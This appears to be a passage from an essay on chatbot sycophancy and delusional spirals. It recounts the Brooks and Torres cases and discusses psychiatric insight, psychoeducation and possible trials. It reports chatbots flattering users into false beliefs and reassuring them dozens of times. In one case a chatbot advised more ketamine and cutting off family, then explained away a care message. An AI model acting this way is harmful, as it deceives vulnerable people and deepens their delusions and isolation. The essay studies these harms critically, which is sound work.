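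The argument that reminders encourage people to confide is also uncertain. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder may have little effect on how much they confide, or on anything else. It could still affect them by bringing that fact to mind at a painful moment. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning regular users to a reminder, a suggestion to take a break, a suggestion to contact a friend, or no message. They would need to measure distress as well as dependence, and have support ready for anyone who became distressed.

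A reminder that the chatbot isn't human also leaves out what Marta most needs to know, since she has never thought it was a person. A notice that it has heard only her side of the quarrel, and would probably have agreed with her sister too, would give her a better reason to doubt it.

### Two people who suspected something

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the number pi, and the conversation turned to his own ideas about mathematics. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next, reports that over 21 days and 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He skipped meals, slept less and sent warnings to government agencies.

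Brooks had doubts from the first night, when he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times. One question, which Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues quote, began "You're not just hyping me up, right", so he had at least considered that the chatbot might be flattering him.

However, the New York Times article also reports that Brooks was unaware of the wider problem of sycophancy in chatbots, so his case doesn't show that general knowledge of flattery fails to protect people. He did suspect flattery, but he took his suspicion to the chatbot that was flattering him. Its fifty reassurances were little better evidence than one, because they all came from the same conversation.

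Eventually Brooks described his theory to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. This broke the delusion. Starting a new conversation may have mattered more than switching to a different company's chatbot. When the journalists gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the original conversation to continue, both affirmed the delusion much as ChatGPT had. This supports Anthropic's advice to start a new conversation, but a chatbot's memory of earlier chats can carry the delusion into the new one unless users turn it off.

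Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, first used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). In May 2025 he began discussing the idea that we live in a computer simulation, and he came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues recount that, on the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

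Torres says that within a week a message advising him to get mental health care appeared and then vanished, and that ChatGPT explained it away (Tom's Hardware). When he later confronted the chatbot, it replied, "I lied. I manipulated," and claimed to have done the same to 12 other people (eWeek, *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*). This confession doesn't prove that he had seen through the chatbot, because it came from the same unreliable source and gave him another dramatic story to believe. Chandra and colleagues report that both men continued to spiral after they began to suspect sycophancy.

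The two cases show that suspicion isn't always enough, but they can't show how often it works, because newspapers are unlikely to report on someone who suspects flattery on the first evening and stops chatting. Both men also became suspicious during the conversation, when they already had reasons to want the story to be true. A lesson beforehand might work better, or people might fail to connect it with a conversation that seemed exceptional. Brooks did have a general warning throughout, a line at the bottom of every conversation saying that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

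### What psychiatrists mean by insight

In psychiatry, insight usually means a patient's understanding of their own condition. In 1990 the psychiatrist Anthony David divided it into three parts: recognising that one has a mental illness, recognising that experiences such as delusions are symptoms of it, and accepting treatment. A patient may have some of these without the others, for example by taking medication regularly while still believing that the neighbours are spying on him.

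In 2004 the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and colleagues published a questionnaire on cognitive insight, their term for the ability to step back from one's beliefs and consider that they may be wrong. It scores willingness to reflect separately from certainty. Brooks showed some willingness to reflect when he asked whether he sounded delusional, but he had no reliable way to find out.

It is unclear whether Brooks had a psychotic illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his conversation saw signs of mania with psychotic features, while his own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Clinical insight is an imperfect model for what people like him lack, because someone with a false belief but no illness would be wrong to conclude that they were ill.

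Psychiatrists have tested teaching in trials of psychoeducation, a structured programme that teaches patients, and often their families, about an illness, its treatment and the early signs of relapse. Xia, Merinder and Belgamwar reviewed 44 trials with 5,142 people in *Psychoeducation for schizophrenia* (2011). Patients who received psychoeducation were about 30% less likely to relapse, or one fewer relapse for roughly every nine people taught, and were more likely to keep taking their medication. The reviewers considered the trials to be of limited quality and thought the true benefits were probably smaller.

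This gives some hope that teaching can help people with a serious disorder, but the comparison has limits:

- Some of the benefit probably came from patients taking their medication more reliably. There is no equivalent drug for dependence on a chatbot, and the nearest thing to following treatment may be limiting its use.
- Psychoeducation usually involves several sessions with trained staff. A label or a two-minute video offers much less.
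- Fewer relapses don't show that teaching makes a current delusion less convincing. Patients may have learned to notice early signs and seek help sooner.

Greater insight can also cause distress. Patients who understand their illness better tend to be more depressed, though it is unclear which causes which. Brooks called realising the truth "totally devastating". A clinician who tells a patient that a chatbot made up their discovery should probably expect distress and plan for it, much as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo advise for reminders.

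### Teaching patients about chatbots

Clinicians' early proposals for helping mostly concern immediate care. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report* recommends making the person safe, assessing them and pausing harmful use of AI. University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis* quotes a clinician who worries about isolated young people who don't understand why chatbots respond as they do. It advises people who explore their mental health with a chatbot to also talk to someone they trust. *Tool or Companion?* discusses implications for clinical practice and separates psychological mechanisms that have direct evidence from those that still need testing.

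Dohnány et al. describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases reinforce each other, while the person becomes more attached to the chatbot and more isolated. If they are right, explaining sycophancy may not be enough once the loop is well established. The person would also need contact with people who don't share the belief. Brooks did not always have this, since his best friend was drawn in too and told him he might be "onto something".

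There also seems to be no validated measure of whether patients understand a chatbot's part in their delusion. One could adapt the three layers of insight by asking whether patients know that chatbots often support false beliefs, whether they can point to places in their own conversation where this happened, and whether they accept that it could happen to them again. The second answer is unusually easy to check because the conversation is already in writing. A clinician could mark the flattering messages independently and compare the two sets of marks. But rereading the conversation might revive the belief, so patients should probably do this only with support and after they have begun to recover.

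Researchers could study dependence and delusions in separate trials. For dependence, they could recruit people who regularly use chatbots for comfort and randomly assign them to lessons about flattery and attachment or to equally long lessons on another subject. Six months or a year later, they would compare the two groups' recorded chatbot use, sleep, time with other people and scores on a dependence scale such as the LLM-D12. If the lessons had an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, the same size as the effect of flattery in the three-week experiment, the trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

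Delusions are too rare for a trial in the general population. Researchers could instead recruit people who have recovered from psychosis and use chatbots, give them all ordinary care, and give half of them lessons about chatbots as well. The figures in the schizophrenia review imply that about 37 in 100 patients relapsed without psychoeducation and 26 in 100 with it. To detect a difference that large, a trial would need roughly 280 people in each group. Lessons about chatbots would probably prevent fewer relapses, because many have nothing to do with a chatbot, so the trial would have to be larger.
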